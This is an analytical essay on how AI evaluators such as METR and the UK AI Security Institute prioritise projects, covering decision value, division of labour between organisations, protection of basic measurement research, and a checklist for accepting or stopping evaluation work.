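In late 2025, METR divided its main work into assessing risks across the industry, measuring capabilities and testing how well companies can monitor AI. It said each would directly inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. It also allowed for "opportunistic projects", such as advising companies on their safety policies. By August 2026, METR had added investigating AI incidents to its plans, two weeks after it agreed to look into the attack on Hugging Face.

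These plans name users, which is a good start, but companies and governments often need different things from an evaluation. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) distinguishes evaluations that help developers improve a model, help customers choose between models, check whether a model is ready for use, or advance science. Developers want quick results with enough detail to find a fault. A comparison between models must be standardised, a check before use should be cautious, and scientific work needs a sound theoretical basis. One project can serve several of these purposes, but its designers must give up something for each.

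The UK institute gives more explicit reasons for choosing its subjects. It considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is best placed to solve it. Its research agenda covers cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, effects on society and manipulation of people.

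The agenda also describes three ways the research is supposed to have an effect. The institute informs officials in Britain and allied governments, turns its findings into international standards, and works with AI companies to find and fix weaknesses. The red-teaming at OpenAI is a clear example of the third. Progress on the other two would be harder to trace, especially if the institute briefs officials in private.

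Asking who is best placed to act is especially useful when staff are scarce, though METR discusses this less directly in its progress reports. A government institute can work with intelligence agencies on cyberattacks, which would be difficult for a California charity like METR, but METR can publish criticism without a minister's approval.

Neither organisation publishes weights or an estimate of the value of each kind of work. METR asked donors for about the same amount for each of its three workstreams, but that doesn't show how it divided its staff. The omission is understandable, since the numbers would be rough and might offend the companies and officials involved. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether either organisation has its priorities in the right order.

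### Who should build which evaluation

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers four arrangements for developing an evaluation: a government develops it, a government works with a contractor, an outside organisation develops it with a grant, or the AI company develops it itself. The paper applies nine criteria in two steps, first to identify which organisations are capable of the work and then which of those are suitable.

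Separating the two steps helps because the most capable organisation may be a bad choice. An AI company usually knows its own models best but has a conflict of interest when it designs the test they must pass. An independent group may have no such conflict but lack the information or skills. For a test based on secret knowledge about weapons, a government team might be the only candidate that passes both steps.

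The method also prevents a mistake that comes from ranking projects only by their value. Imagine that METR could spend 20 staff-weeks on either of two projects, one worth 10 and the other worth 8. A university could do the more valuable project but not the other. If METR chooses the project worth 10, the university can't do the remaining one, and the total is 10. If METR leaves that project to the university and does the one worth 8, the total is 18. This works only if the university takes the project on, so METR should ask before it declines.

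Thurnherr and colleagues point out that developing an evaluation and conducting it are sometimes hard to tell apart. Where evaluators can separate the two, they can save staff time. For example, a government unit can run evaluations on METR's Hawk platform without METR's help. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and brokers who connect evaluators with AI companies, all of which would make it easier for an overloaded evaluator to pass work to someone else.

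### Would this starve basic research?

A serious objection to choosing projects by their decision value is that this undervalues basic research on measurement. Such research helps with decisions that nobody can name yet, so if the estimate counts only named decisions, its estimated value will be close to zero. An evaluator that followed such estimates would spend all its time on reviews and repairs, using methods that were slowly going out of date.

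This is worrying given the state of the science. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Better scheduling of reviews won't solve that problem. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the update's more creative tests but said understanding these abilities would take much more work, according to Newsroom America.

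Decision value includes value from later decisions, and an evaluator can estimate some of it by asking which future projects would use a method. In the staffing example, a four-person team had a value of 2, and dropping it was very slightly better than keeping it. If that team worked on methods that made the other three activities 5% more valuable, keeping it would give a total of 30.8 instead of 29.5. Even a team with no direct value would be worth keeping if it raised the value of the others by more than about 7%.

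UK AISI uses safety cases to connect basic research to later decisions. Its alignment team sketches a safety case for a promising approach and looks for the steps that nobody can yet support. It then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem that researchers in an existing field could solve. Theoretical projects therefore have a purpose before anyone has a particular model or release date in mind. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that the institute also does and funds research on safeguards because it believes AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them.

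The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Some research turns out to be useful in ways nobody foresaw, and an estimate made beforehand will miss that value. A busy evaluator will also find it easy to postpone work that has no deadline. It therefore makes sense to reserve some staff for research on methods and let them choose projects partly on scientific promise. The UK institute does something similar by treating the science of evaluations as a separate area of research.

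The staffing example suggests that a modest reserve lowers the total only slightly. Giving four of the 30 people to the activity with the lowest weight, instead of dropping it, reduced the total by 0.04. Reserving half the staff would be much harder to justify.

### Questions to ask before accepting a project

An evaluator could answer most of these questions in an afternoon, and should write down the answers so that it can check them later.

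1. Who will use the result, for which decision, and by what date? "The public" or "policymakers" is acceptable only if the evaluator can describe how the result will reach them.
2. What will that person do if the result is bad? If a company won't say before the work begins, the evaluator should assume a low chance of action.
3. What would happen without the project? This includes the chance that the company finds the problem itself, or that another evaluator does the work in time.
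4. How few people could do it well, and are they free in the same weeks? People who can't see the confidential material don't count.
5. What can the company withhold, edit or cancel? If the project is meant to let readers judge the evidence for themselves, heavy redaction could remove most of its value.
6. Would a smaller version be enough for now? METR has suggested that narrower first investigations of an incident could give people basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Hugging Face inquiry began this way.
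7. How long will the result stay useful? If it takes six months to produce and the models change every two, the lesson needs to apply to more than one model.
8. What will remain afterwards? A reusable test, dataset or piece of software can justify a project whose main result expires quickly.
9. What would make the evaluator stop?

It is easiest to decide when to stop a project before anyone has put months into it. Reasonable grounds include a missed deadline, the loss of essential access, and an early finding that no remaining result could change the decision. An evaluator should also stop or redesign a repeated measurement when most models pass every task or the participants no longer represent the people it wants to study. METR did this with its developer trial, but only after developers had completed hundreds of tasks.

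Staff time already spent on a project shouldn't affect the choice to finish it. Say a project has used 15 of its planned 20 staff-weeks when the company makes its decision early, which reduces the value of the finished report from 10 to 1. The remaining five staff-weeks would produce work worth 2 on another project, so the evaluator should stop. If the report were still worth 3 because other companies could use it, the evaluator should finish.
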